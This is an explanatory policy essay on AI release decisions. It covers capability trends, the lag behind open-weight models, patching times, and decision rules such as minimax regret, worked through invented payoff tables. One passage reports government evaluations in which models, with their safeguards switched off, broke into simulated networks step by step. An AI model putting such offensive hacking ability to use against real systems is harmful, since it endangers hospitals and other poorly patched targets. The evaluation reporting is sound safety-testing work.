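A different measure moved much more sharply in 2026. Developers start by training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later. Pretraining loss measures how good the predictions are. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

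where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure, which it calls log-perplexity, for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability the models gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it.

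Multiplying capability growth by seven would be a mistake, because OpenAI's models improved enormously while their loss barely changed. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also had similar losses (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The factor of seven is large partly because loss had been falling at a rate so close to zero.

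The break may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Such a backlog can run out. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the test sample was small.

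On December 4 Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development. The loss data are a reason to take the high end of a range for capability growth seriously and to test a future in which growth goes well past it, though they don't provide a number for that future.

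### Jumps in hacking ability

A general capability index can rise smoothly while a particular dangerous ability jumps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly by time horizon, the length of the longest task, in human experts' working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That revision raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded the revised trend.

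AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into and cross step by step without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

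*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the hardest cyber range, a hardened network, in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The testers had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-defended company would be harder to break into. Even so, a smooth trend line through the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors would not have predicted that the next model would succeed every time. Scenarios for growth in hacking ability therefore need to include sudden jumps as well as faster and slower steady growth.

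### How the forecasts of 2025 fared

Asking forecasters for their ranges may not spare analysts this work, because many forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. On a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He expected more than most of the panel did, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

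Three of Todd's five forecasts fell inside his stated intervals, and the other two were much too slow. Those two misses alone don't show that his intervals were badly judged, since even well-judged 80% intervals would produce at least two misses in five about a quarter of the time. The stronger evidence is that nearly everyone else also underestimated the pace of progress. Most forecasters expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon on METR's tests, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and the models reached it in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

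So a range drawn from the middle of expert opinion in 2025 would have missed much of what happened. Todd attributes his errors partly to assuming that the fast trend since 2024 would slow halfway back to the old one. He also misjudged the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters would have done better with a range that included the fastest serious scenario. Todd puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Analysts should therefore widen their ranges for capability without assuming that harm and benefit will grow at the same rate as capability.

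### How far open-weight models lag

The best public measurement of the open-weight lag comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI matched each open model to an earlier closed model with similar performance and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On cyber ranges, it only reached the level of Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

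Other estimates differ because they cover different tasks and dates. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for models in general, based on other organisations' data. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quotes AISI official Andrew Strait as suggesting five to seven months. AISI or its staff supplied the July measurement, the *Trends Report* range and Strait's figure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated sources would be.

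AISI's method could overstate or understate the lag. The testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. An attacker on a budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but repeated attempts help only if the model can occasionally get past the step where it usually stalls.

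A bias towards short lags is harder to remove. Researchers can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. For abilities that no open model has matched, they know only that the lag is at least the time elapsed so far, and if they leave those cases out, the average is too low. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match those jumps between August and November 2026. AISI also warned against applying its figures to other capabilities, so a government worried about biological weapons has much less evidence to use.

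### How policy changes the lag

The lag is partly a result of policy, most clearly of chip controls. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and their developers need advanced chips to train them. Many have rented American-designed chips in data centres outside China. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

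Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose an open developer releases a model every six months, and each one matches the closed frontier of four months earlier. The newest capabilities in each release become downloadable four months after they appeared in a closed model, while those it just missed become downloadable with the next release, ten months after they appeared. Lags therefore range from four to ten months and average seven. With a year between releases, they would range from four to sixteen months and average ten. These figures assume that no other open developer fills the gap, but one probably would while several companies publish weights.

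Limits on distillation could also lengthen the lag. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which lets a developer catch up without repeating all the original work. A closed developer can make this harder by banning suspicious accounts or hiding its model's reasoning. Hedlin, by contrast, suggests that closed developers sell American open developers the right to distil their models, and that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that deliver open models meeting set standards. He thinks American open models could carry safeguards that are hard to strip out. If those safeguards failed, though, the policy would have shortened the time defenders have.

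Vetting rules can also change the lag. Suppose officials hold a closed model for 30 days and exempt open ones, as the White House reportedly considered doing in August. An open developer working independently would keep to its own schedule, so the lag between the closed and open releases would shrink by a month. But an open developer that needs to distil the closed model would also start a month late, and the lag would stay about the same. An analyst who uses the same range for the lag under every strategy will miss these effects and may misjudge what vetting achieves.

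### How fast defenders can act

Installing software patches usually takes longer than writing them. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still open after a year. Attackers typically began mass exploitation within five days. The 2025 edition gave a median of 32 days to fix flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, but organisations fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws over the year.

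A four-month lag therefore leaves defenders about two months to find the flaws and write the patches if half of the affected systems are to be safe in time. No lag in AISI's range would be long enough for the slowest systems to be patched. Modelling the speed of defence thus requires at least two inputs, the time until half of the targets are protected and the share still exposed long afterwards. The second could matter more, since a criminal gang needs only one hospital that hasn't updated.

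Verizon's figures have gaps in the areas that matter most to this decision. They come from organisations that scan their own systems for flaws, which are probably better run than average. They leave out small clinics and water utilities that never scan, and equipment whose maker has stopped issuing patches. The figures also predate the models of 2026, which can find flaws much faster than software maintainers are used to receiving them. It is not yet clear whether patching times will fall because AI helps with the work or rise because AI creates too much of it.

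In biology the wait can be far longer. British regulators authorised the first fully tested covid-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants to cut the time to 100 days, but nobody has done it. Vaccines also take time to reach people after authorisation. By the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

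The evidence supports starting ranges like these. The bounds are judgements, so an analyst should also test values outside them to see whether the recommended strategy changes.

| Quantity | Starting range | Reason for the low end | Reason for the high end | Largest gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | 6 to 29 index points a year, plus sudden jumps | Gains from reasoning run out | The whole frontier matches the trend reported for Anthropic | Results that companies keep private |
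| Open-weight lag for hacking | 3 to 22 months | Slightly below AISI's shortest figure | Epoch's longest figure from 2024; tighter chip controls | Abilities that no open model has matched |
| Time to patch half of the affected systems | 1 to 2 months after a patch exists | Verizon's 2025 figure for edge devices | Verizon's 2024 figure | Small organisations and the effect of AI on the workload |
| Time to authorise a vaccine | 100 days to 4 years or more | An international target | The record before covid-19 | How long delivery would take after that |

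### Why the inputs must move together

It is tempting to let a computer pick a value from each range independently. This goes wrong when the quantities depend on each other, as capability growth and the lag do. The distance between the best closed and best open model, in index points, is

gap = growth per year × lag in months / 12.

If capability grows by 14 points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. If growth doubles to 28 points a year and the lag stays the same, the gap becomes 14 points. Defenders with access to the closed model still have six months to prepare, but their tools are much further ahead of the attackers', and the abilities that will later reach attackers are changing twice as fast.

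The lag may not stay at six months. Suppose open developers always train with the same fraction of the leaders' computing power, and this keeps them about 7 points behind. If growth doubles, they cover those 7 points in three months instead of six, so defenders lose half their time. But if growth doubles because the leading companies use powerful unreleased models to do their research, and open developers have nothing comparable, the lag could grow beyond six months. An analyst who doubles growth but keeps the lag at six months implicitly assumes that open developers speed up just enough to maintain it.

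Defence depends on the same causes. Stronger models write patches faster, but they also uncover more flaws for overworked technicians to deal with. In Todd's scoring, mathematics, programming and time horizons all beat most forecasts in the same period, which is further evidence that surprises occur together. Drawing each variable independently would understate the chance of that combination and generate implausible futures, such as one where strict chip controls have no effect on Chinese developers.

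A better approach is to vary the causes (access to chips, the ease of distillation and the amount of research that AI does) and calculate growth, the lag and patching times from them. This makes the links explicit, so other people can challenge them. The links are also uncertain. Nobody has established whether faster growth at the frontier shortens or lengthens the lag, so the analysis should include futures of both kinds.

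## Minimax regret and other rules for choosing without probabilities

Ranges for capability growth, open-weight lag and patching times define a set of possible futures but not how likely each one is. Officials who can't agree on those probabilities can still choose a strategy by a fixed rule. Statisticians and economists have proposed several such rules since the 1940s, and different rules can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same predictions about what each strategy would do in each future.

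The table below gives invented payoffs for four strategies in three futures, where higher numbers are better. The new capability is benign in the first future and dangerous in the other two, which differ in whether comparable open-weight models appear slowly or quickly.

| Strategy | Benign capability | Dangerous, slow spread | Dangerous, fast spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 0 | −20 |
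| Vetting | 85 | 60 | −15 |
| Defence | 92 | 40 | 35 |
| Both | 78 | 72 | 30 |

If the capability is benign, every precaution has drawbacks and no benefit. If it is dangerous, vetting helps a great deal until attackers can download a substitute and hardly at all afterwards, while defensive investment helps both before and after. The closest comparison is between defence alone and defence with vetting. Adding vetting makes the outcome 14 units worse in the benign future and 5 units worse in the fast-spread future, but 32 units better in the slow-spread future.

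### Dominance and maximin

Let *w*(*c*, *s*) be the payoff of strategy *c* in future *s*. Strategy *d* dominates strategy *c* if *w*(*d*, *s*) is at least as high as *w*(*c*, *s*) in every future and higher in at least one. We can reject a dominated strategy without probabilities, because switching to the one that dominates it can't lower the payoff and might raise it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) reports a consensus on this point and says that the hard part is choosing among the remaining strategies. None of the four strategies here is dominated. Even vetting, which isn't the best in any column, beats each of the others in at least one.

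The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maximin rule, which looks only at the worst that each strategy could lead to:

choose the *c* with the highest value of min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*).

The worst payoffs are −20 for no action, −15 for vetting, 35 for defence and 30 for doing both, so maximin selects defence. All four come from the fast-spread future, so maximin selects the best strategy for that future, and the payoffs in the other two do not affect the choice. If doing both had a payoff of 7,200 instead of 72 in the slow-spread future, maximin would still select defence because its payoff in the fast-spread future is 5 units higher.

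Leonard Savage, whose theorem Bayesians rely on, called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. He also warned that it can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they gather. Manski explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019) that this happens in a standard problem, choosing between two medical treatments after a randomised trial, because the maximin choice is the same whatever the results. A government applying maximin to the table would have the same problem, since months of monitoring might make fast spread look much less likely, but the choice would not change unless the evidence ruled fast spread out.

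The Hurwicz rule is less gloomy. It scores each strategy by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs:

score = *h* × worst payoff + (1 − *h*) × best payoff,

where *h* runs from 0 for an optimist to 1 for a pessimist. Defence has a better worst payoff than both (35 against 30) and a better best payoff (92 against 78). It therefore scores higher at every value of *h*, and the 32 units by which it loses in the slow-spread future never enter the calculation. Mogensen and Thorstad make this complaint about a related rule that works with sets of probabilities. The most optimistic and most pessimistic views settle the matter between them, and moderate views have no influence.

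### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative compares each strategy with the best that anyone could have done in the same future. The regret of strategy *c* in future *s* is

*R*(*c*, *s*) = max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

and minimax regret chooses the *c* with the lowest value of max over *s* of *R*(*c*, *s*). The best available payoffs in the three futures are 100, 72 and 35. Subtracting each strategy's payoffs from those gives its regrets.

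| Strategy | Benign capability | Dangerous, slow spread | Dangerous, fast spread | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 72 | 55 | 72 |
| Vetting | 15 | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| Defence | 8 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Both | 22 | 0 | 5 | 22 |

Minimax regret selects both. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) interprets maximum regret, shown in the last column, as the most compensation a government could owe if it had to compensate people for losses caused by its wrong decisions. With both, it would owe at most 22 units, for burdening a harmless technology, compared with 72 under no action, for leaving people exposed to a danger that vetting and defence together could have reduced.

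The two rules give different answers because the fast-spread future is bad whatever the government does. Under maximin, that future alone determines the choice because its payoffs are low. Regret excludes the loss that no strategy could have prevented, which leaves both only 5 units below the best option in that future. Manski notes that the rules are sure to give the same answer only in special cases, chiefly when the best achievable payoff is the same in every future. Lempert and colleagues also measure regret, but they do so across thousands of futures and do not base the choice on the worst figure alone.

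Someone with probabilities could use the same table to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose the two dangerous futures are equally likely and the benign one has probability *q*. Across the dangerous futures, taking no action has an average payoff of −10 and defence has an average of 37.5. Taking no action therefore beats defence only if 8*q* > 47.5(1 − *q*), which means *q* must exceed 47.5/55.5, or about 86%. Defence has the highest expected payoff when *q* is between about 49% and 86%, and doing both has the highest when *q* is below about 49%.

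An adviser who thinks the capability is 70% likely to be benign, and splits the remaining 30% evenly among the other possibilities, should therefore reject the minimax regret choice and fund defence alone. Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but the option it selects can still conflict with the probabilities a sensible person holds.

The choice between defence alone and doing both depends on the probability of the slow-spread future. Doing both has the higher expected payoff if that probability is above 14/46 (about 30%), and defence alone does if it is below 5/37 (about 14%), however the remaining probability is divided. Vetting alone ranks first only if officials put the probability of dangerous capability with fast spread below about 2.5%, and even then only for some values of the other two probabilities. These thresholds come from invented payoffs, but officials could calculate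 the equivalents for a real table.

### Counting one kind of error more heavily

Asymmetric regret gives different weights to a unit lost by restricting a safe model and a unit lost by releasing a dangerous one, which have counted equally so far. For a yes-or-no policy whose true net benefit is Δ, *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) sets the regret at Δ for rejecting a good policy and at *K*|Δ| for adopting a harmful one. When *K* is above 1, wrongly adopting a policy counts for more than wrongly rejecting one. Opocher credits Tetenov (2012) with extending minimax regret in this way.

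Decision makers must first choose which policy bears the burden of proof. If it is the release of a model, a high *K* protects the public from dangerous releases, much as drug regulators require a manufacturer to show that a new medicine works. If it is the vetting regime, the same *K* protects developers from needless regulation. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) observes that governments usually place the burden of proof on whatever is new, and finds no intrinsic reason to do so. That convention doesn't settle the choice for AI, because both the model and the vetting regime are new.

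One possible reason for a high *K* on release is that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. But an analyst who has already lowered the payoffs to reflect this would count it twice by also raising *K*.

In the table, the largest regret for the "defence" option (32) comes from restricting too little, and the largest for the "both" option (22) comes from restricting too much. If regret from restricting too little is multiplied by *K*, minimax regret selects defence only when 32*K* is less than 22, or *K* is below about 0.69. An official would have to care considerably more about lost benefits than about equal amounts of harm before the rule selected an option without vetting.

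### An unwanted option can change the choice

Suppose someone proposes a fifth strategy, in which the government subsidises the open release of powerful models. Its invented payoffs are 115, −40 and −60, which make it the best strategy if the capability is benign and by far the worst if it isn't. Its maximum regret is 112, so the rule never chooses it.

The proposal still changes the result, because it raises the best achievable payoff in the benign future from 100 to 115 and so adds 15 to every other strategy's regret there. The maximum regret of doing both vetting and defence rises from 22 to 37. The regret of defence alone rises from 8 to 23 in the benign future, but its maximum is still the 32 from the slow-spread future. Defence alone now has the lowest maximum regret, so under minimax regret the government drops vetting because of a policy it was never going to adopt.

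The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He thought a reasonable rule should not let an undesirable strategy influence the choice among the others. Manski replies that Chernoff never explained why anyone should accept that principle. Manski judges a rule by its effect on welfare, and by that measure menu dependence does no obvious harm, because when minimax regret selects a single option, that option isn't dominated. He also cites Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that consistency principles of this kind aren't enough by themselves to determine whether a rule is good.

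The reply has some merit. If open release really could deliver 115 units, then restricting a benign technology gives up more benefit than officials had realised, and it is reasonable to take that into account. But anyone can propose an option. In this table, any proposal estimated to deliver more than 110 units in the benign future will displace both, even if it would be disastrous in the other two futures. A lobby that opposed vetting would only need to get its plan onto the list with an optimistic estimate, without persuading anyone to accept the plan.

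A government using minimax regret can limit this by considering only options it has the power and money to carry out. It can also repeat the calculation, removing each losing option in turn. If removing an option changes the winner, officials should report this with the result, because the recommendation depends on how seriously they take that option.

### One extreme future

An analyst could add a long halt on release to the original four strategies. The halt scores 0 in the benign future, 20 in the slow-spread future and −25 in the fast-spread future. Vetting, defence and the combination of the two each dominate it, so the analyst would normally discard it at once.

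Then someone adds a fourth future, in which released models contribute to a catastrophe that patches and screening do little to limit. Its payoffs are −1,000 for no action, −400 for vetting, −900 for defence, −350 for both and −50 for the halt.

| Strategy | Benign | Slow spread | Fast spread | Catastrophe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 72 | 55 | 950 | 950 |
| Vetting | 15 | 12 | 50 | 350 | 350 |
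| Defence | 8 | 32 | 0 | 850 | 850 |
| Both | 22 | 0 | 5 | 300 | 300 |
| Long halt | 100 | 52 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

Under minimax regret, the halt is the best choice because its maximum regret is 100, compared with 300 for both other options. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, so the result is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is one in three or one in a billion. Maximin also selects the halt. A critic of AI could therefore get a halt under either rule by adding a bad enough future to the list, and a supporter could prevent it by getting that future removed.

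One reply is to restrict the list to credible futures. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe two ways of getting the list wrong. People who believe too firmly in a single account leave out futures that could happen, and may then reject as dominated a strategy that they need, such as the halt if the catastrophe is a real possibility. People who disregard good evidence keep futures that they should have ruled out. But Dominitz and Manski admit that "credible" and "realistic" are vague terms too. Opocher notes that the worst cases behind minimax results are often implausible, and suggests updating the worst case as data arrive. That works for the open-weight lag, which researchers can measure, but less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a year without one is weak evidence against it.

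A second reply brings in partial probabilities. Officials who can't agree on the chance of catastrophe may still agree on a ceiling for it. Manski describes a hybrid rule, called Γ-minimax regret, that accepts such limits and minimises the highest average regret they allow. Suppose the chance of the fourth future is at most *u*, with no limits on the other three. The worst case for both then puts probability *u* on the catastrophe and the rest on the benign future, which gives an average regret of

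300*u* + 22(1 − *u*) = 22 + 278*u*.

The halt's regret is highest, at 100, when the future is certain to be benign. The Both option therefore has a lower maximum regret than the halt if *u* is below 78/278, or about 28%.

The ceiling depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If the fourth future's payoffs were a hundred times worse for every strategy except the halt, the halt would rank first unless *u* was below about 0.22%. Few people could defend a ceiling that low for an event with no track record. When the possible loss is very large, Γ-minimax regret is almost as sensitive to one extreme future as the original rule.

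The third reply is to minimise average regret instead of maximum regret. This requires probabilities, since an average needs weights. It also always picks the same strategy as maximising expected value, because a strategy's average regret is the average of the best achievable payoffs, which is the same for every strategy, minus its own average payoff. If the three original futures are equally likely relative to one another, the halt beats both other strategies only when the catastrophe has a probability above about 17%.

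Officials who think a plain average gives too little weight to large losses can transform regret before averaging it. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) examines rules that transform regret and then take either an average or the worst case. Squaring, for example, makes a regret of 300 count nine times as much as a regret of 100. With squared regrets and the same weights, the halt beats both once the catastrophe is more than about 5.5% likely. Squaring therefore gives extreme futures more influence than expected value does, but that influence still depends on how likely they are.

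No version of these rules protects against a future nobody has listed. Manski says that decision theory deals with known unknowns and does not attempt to address unknown unknowns.

### Releasing to a share of users

The strategies so far apply to everyone at once. When a government can treat some people one way and some another, minimax regret can recommend dividing them. Manski introduces the idea with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that one works, but not which, and giving a patient both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either all of them live or all of them die. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half will certainly live, so the community can hedge in a way that no single patient can.

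Suppose that full release of a hosted model would gain *B* units if the model is safe and lose *H* if it is not, compared with withholding it. The government lets a share *s* of users have it, picked at random. If the model is safe, the government regrets the users it left out, and its regret is (1 − *s*)*B*. If the model is unsafe, it regrets the users it let in, and its regret is *sH*. Raising *s* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

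(1 − *s*)*B* = *sH*, which gives *s* = *B*/(*B* + *H*).

With invented values of *B* = 10 and *H* = 40, the share is 10/50, or 20%. The regret is then 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the model is safe and 0.2 × 40 = 8 if it isn't. The maximum regret would be 40 for full release and 10 for withholding the model. Splitting therefore lowers the best available maximum from 10 to 8, a modest gain given the work of running a lottery. Splitting helps most when *B* and *H* are equal, because it then halves the maximum regret. If regret is asymmetric, with harm from a wrong release counting *K* times, the share becomes *B*/(*B* + *KH*), which is about 11% when *K* is 2.

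This version assumes that officials know what happens if they withhold the model. They may not, because a rival could release an equivalent. Manski's more general formula handles this by giving each option a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. The share who get the model is

(*U* for release − *L* for withholding) / [(*U* for release − *L* for withholding) + (*U* for withholding − *L* for release)].

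If the value of release is between −40 and 10, and the value of withholding is between −20 and 0 because a substitute might do harm anyway, the share rises to 30/70, or about 43%. The formula allows any combination of values within those ranges, including −40 for release and 0 for withholding. If a substitute would make both options bad together, some of those combinations can't happen and the right share will differ.

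Manski's case for sharing is stronger when the government can learn from the first group. In his example, a school district is considering a summer programme for pupils about to enter high school. Pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average without the programme, and with it the average could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The rule first assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils to the programme. In his invented data, 90% of those pupils pass their first year, which narrows the possible average to between 0.9 and 3.9 years and raises the share to 40%. The share then rises to 50%, 70% and 100% as more results come in. A government could expand access to a model in the same way, or raise a cap in steps. If early monitoring cut the largest plausible loss from 40 units to 10, the share would rise from 20% to 50%.

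Two features of AI make this harder. Manski's first group is a random sample of the people the policy will eventually cover, whereas staged access usually starts with screened organisations. A month without incidents among hospitals and banks is weak evidence of what criminals will do with the model. Rare disasters are also unlikely to show up in a small group, so early results may narrow the estimated range of everyday harms without changing the worst case.

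People may also object to a lottery. If two clinics are alike and only one gets a tool that finds flaws in its software, the other has reason to complain. Manski answers that both had the same chance of getting it, and that Americans already accept random tax audits and jury service. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity*, found that minimax regret recommends fractional rules in a large class of planning problems, but Opocher reports that governments rarely use them.

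The formula also holds only if harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That is doubtful even for hosted models, because one capable attacker in the chosen 20% might do most of the damage that the whole population could. It is false for downloadable weights, because anyone in the chosen group can pass on a copy, so releasing weights to 20% of applicants in effect releases them to everyone. With *B* = 10 and *H* = 40, the regret in the unsafe case is then 40 for any share above zero, and the minimax-regret choice is to withhold the model. Manski recognised the same limit in climate policy, where a government can regulate emissions differently from firm to firm, but every firm's emissions affect the whole planet.

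### Robust satisficing

Another approach asks for a result that is good enough. To satisfice is to accept any option that meets a set standard, and robust satisficing prefers the strategy that meets the standard under the widest range of assumptions. With a standard of *t*, the score of strategy *c* is

the size of the set of assumptions under which *c* pays at least *t*.

Lempert and colleagues recommend a version of satisficing. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether it makes sense as a principle. They reject the defence that it is a rule of thumb that works in practice, because the methods are too new and the policies too long-term to have a record of success. They also think the economist Herbert Simon's case for satisficing doesn't apply. Simon was advising people who meet options one at a time and must decide when to stop looking, whereas a government comparing four strategies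 can see them all.

Their own defence is to treat the choice as an election. Each voter represents one set of probabilities consistent with the evidence, and philosophers call the group a credal committee. Suppose a committee has five voters who all think the two dangerous futures are equally likely but disagree about the chance that the capability is benign. Based on the original table, they expect these payoffs.

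| Chance of a benign capability | No action | Vetting | Defence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 28.8 | 43.0 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 23.0 | 41.3 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 53.8 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| 70% | 67.0 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| 90% | 89.0 | 78.8 | 86.6 | 75.3 |

If each adviser votes only for a favourite, "defence" and "both" get two votes each and "no action" gets one. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that such elections suffer from vote-splitting. If "both" were divided into two almost equally good versions, one with 30 days of testing and one with 45, its two supporters might split between them. "Defence" would then win with two votes, although nobody had changed their mind about anything important. This is a serious flaw because analysts can divide any policy into as many variants as they like.

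Robust satisficing works more like approval voting, in which each adviser votes for every acceptable strategy. With a standard of 50 units, doing nothing gets two votes, vetting gets three, defence gets four, and combining vetting and defence gets five. Splitting the combined strategy into two versions doesn't hurt it, because its supporters can vote for each version. Adding subsidised open release doesn't change the winner either, because it gets two votes and takes none from the other strategies.

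That protection requires a fixed standard, and Lempert and colleagues usually define "good enough" by regret. If a strategy is acceptable in a future when its regret is at most 25, "both" is acceptable in all three original futures and "defence" in two. Adding open release to the options raises regrets in the benign future, so "both" drops to two and the strategies tie. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that immunity to irrelevant options matters more. They add that a catastrophe is bad whatever the alternatives were, so a planet becoming uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it.

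Their argument for a fixed standard holds up in the example, but the result then depends heavily on the level of the standard. At 50 units, the "both" option wins with five votes. At 70, defence wins with two votes, and the other options get one each. At 40, defence and "both" tie with five votes each. Mogensen and Thorstad don't say how a government should set the level, and advisers who know the payoffs could pick one that gives the result they want.

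A fixed standard also doesn't solve the problem of the extreme future if analysts count futures instead of using probabilities. With the halt and the fourth future included, the "defence" and "both" strategies tie under a standard of 0, each meeting it in three of the four futures. Under a standard of −100, meant to rule out catastrophe, only the halt passes in all four. The count doesn't reflect how unlikely the fourth future is or how far a strategy falls below the standard, so a loss of 350 counts the same as a loss of 1,000.

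Satisficing can also fail to rule out a strategy that is needlessly worse than another. A version of "both" that did 3 units worse in every future would still satisfy all five advisers at a standard of 50, so it would tie with the original. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition and removing dominated strategies separately, which would eliminate the worse version here without any drawback.

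Mogensen and Thorstad object that counting futures relies on hidden probabilities, and the same objection applies to counting votes. Giving five advisers one vote each looks like treating five probability estimates as equally likely to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply for people who think that evidence is sometimes too weak to support any exact probability. On that view no adviser has the correct estimate, so the number of votes for a strategy doesn't measure the chance that its supporters are right. But writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct estimate exists. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

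Mogensen and Thorstad regard another gap in their argument as the largest. They show that approval voting handles some problems better than voting for favourites, but one of the voting methods that use no standard of acceptability might be better still. Their argument gives a government that has already decided to satisfice a reason to prefer fixed standards to regret-based ones, but it does not show that the government should satisfice.

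## A model of who gains access when a model is withheld

Filling in a payoff table for a release decision requires judging how much a restriction achieves when attackers can get a similar model another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) proposes a way to calculate this. It starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only people who lack a substitute, who may more often be defenders than attackers.

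### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people who might use a dangerous model into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute if a developer withholds the model. They might steal a model, use a rival's release, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary. Opportunistic attackers won't go to that trouble, and their number grows as access gets cheaper and easier. Distributed defenders are the many people who maintain and protect software, from volunteer programmers to hospital technicians.

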